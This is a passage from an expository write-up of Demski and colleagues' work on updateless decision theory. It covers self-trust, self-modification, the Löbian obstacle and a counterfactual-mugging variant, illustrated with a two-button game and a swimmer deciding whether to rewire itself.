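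That uncertainty can make UDT 1.0 choose badly. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased in between. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 dollars for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability p to pressing green on the other occasion, the expected payoff in dollars is 10p for green and 5(1 − p) for red. It therefore presses red whenever p is below one third, although pressing green twice would earn more.

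For UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues need to assume only that a policy's value depends on its outward behaviour. Any self-modifying policy then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without modifying itself, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes a single choice that settles everything, so no decision depends on trusting another. The agent also violates the Vingean principle by working out every response in advance.

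UDT 1.0 is closer to a realistic agent. Their first result for it assumes that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own. This rules out cases like the two buttons, but Demski and colleagues call it a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Their main theorem replaces it with five assumptions:

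- **Limited self-modification:** a self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself self-modifying.
- **Fine-grained fairness:** a self-modifying action is worth the same as its lookalike would be if the agent already had the new response.
- **Faith in joint argmax:** suppose the agent's other response will be the one that belongs to the best combination of actions, whichever that is. The agent then expects to do at least as well as the best specific combination it can name.
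- **Action coordination:** the agent is certain that the response it ranks best on its own also belongs to the best combination.
- **Knowledge of decision procedure:** the agent is certain that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it need not know which action the rule will select.

The swimmer can illustrate the proof. Suppose it considers jumping in while rewiring itself so that it will swim.

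1. By fine-grained fairness, this is worth the same as an ordinary jump if the agent already responds to the water by swimming.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary first action and a response to the water.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects at least as much from its best ordinary first action if its response to the water will be the one in the best combination, whichever that is.
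4. By action coordination, this is the response that the agent will rank best on its own.
5. By knowledge of decision procedure, the agent is already certain that it will choose this response. The supposition therefore adds nothing, and what remains is the plain value of its best ordinary action.

Rewiring itself is therefore no better than the best ordinary action, and the swimmer has no reason to do it.

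### Where the Löbian obstacle went

A swimmer that is only 98 per cent sure it will swim must violate one of these assumptions, and which one depends on the source of its doubt. If it doubts that its arms will carry out its decision, it lacks knowledge of its decision procedure. The cleaning robot is in this position, so the theorem does not cover it, and it may well be right to want a repair. If the swimmer trusts its arms but is unsure whether its calculation in the water will rank swimming above sinking, it violates faith in joint argmax.

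Self-trust therefore depends mostly on that assumption. Demski and colleagues admit that it is strong. They compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. An earlier version of the theorem, in an appendix, contains a similar assumption.

Löb's theorem prevented the proof-based agent from inferring "this action is safe" from "my later self will have a proof that this action is safe". The UDT agent must make a corresponding inference, from "my later self will choose whatever it ranks best" to "the result will be as good as the best I can name now". No theorem rules this out. The inference would hold trivially for an agent that could foresee all its own calculations, but an agent that still has thinking to do needs some reason to believe it holds, and Demski and colleagues simply assume that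 it does.

Self-reference also remains a problem, because faith in joint argmax places one expected value inside another. The agent therefore has to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues suggest that the probabilistic logic of Christiano and colleagues could handle this without contradiction, though no feasible program can compute that logic.

They would prefer to start from logical induction, but an agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) acts on the commitments it would have made at the outset, when a logical inductor's beliefs can be almost arbitrary. The agent needs a way to benefit from its later thinking without giving up the commitments that make it trust itself.

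Demski and colleagues want an agent that uses the results of its own thinking unless it has a good reason not to. It should treat them as it would treat practice tosses in a variant of counterfactual mugging. In this variant the coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them, and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay. UDT 1.1 handles both cases correctly. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions on a logical inductor would let UDT 1.0 treat its own thinking this way, but they have not yet proved a theorem about such an agent.
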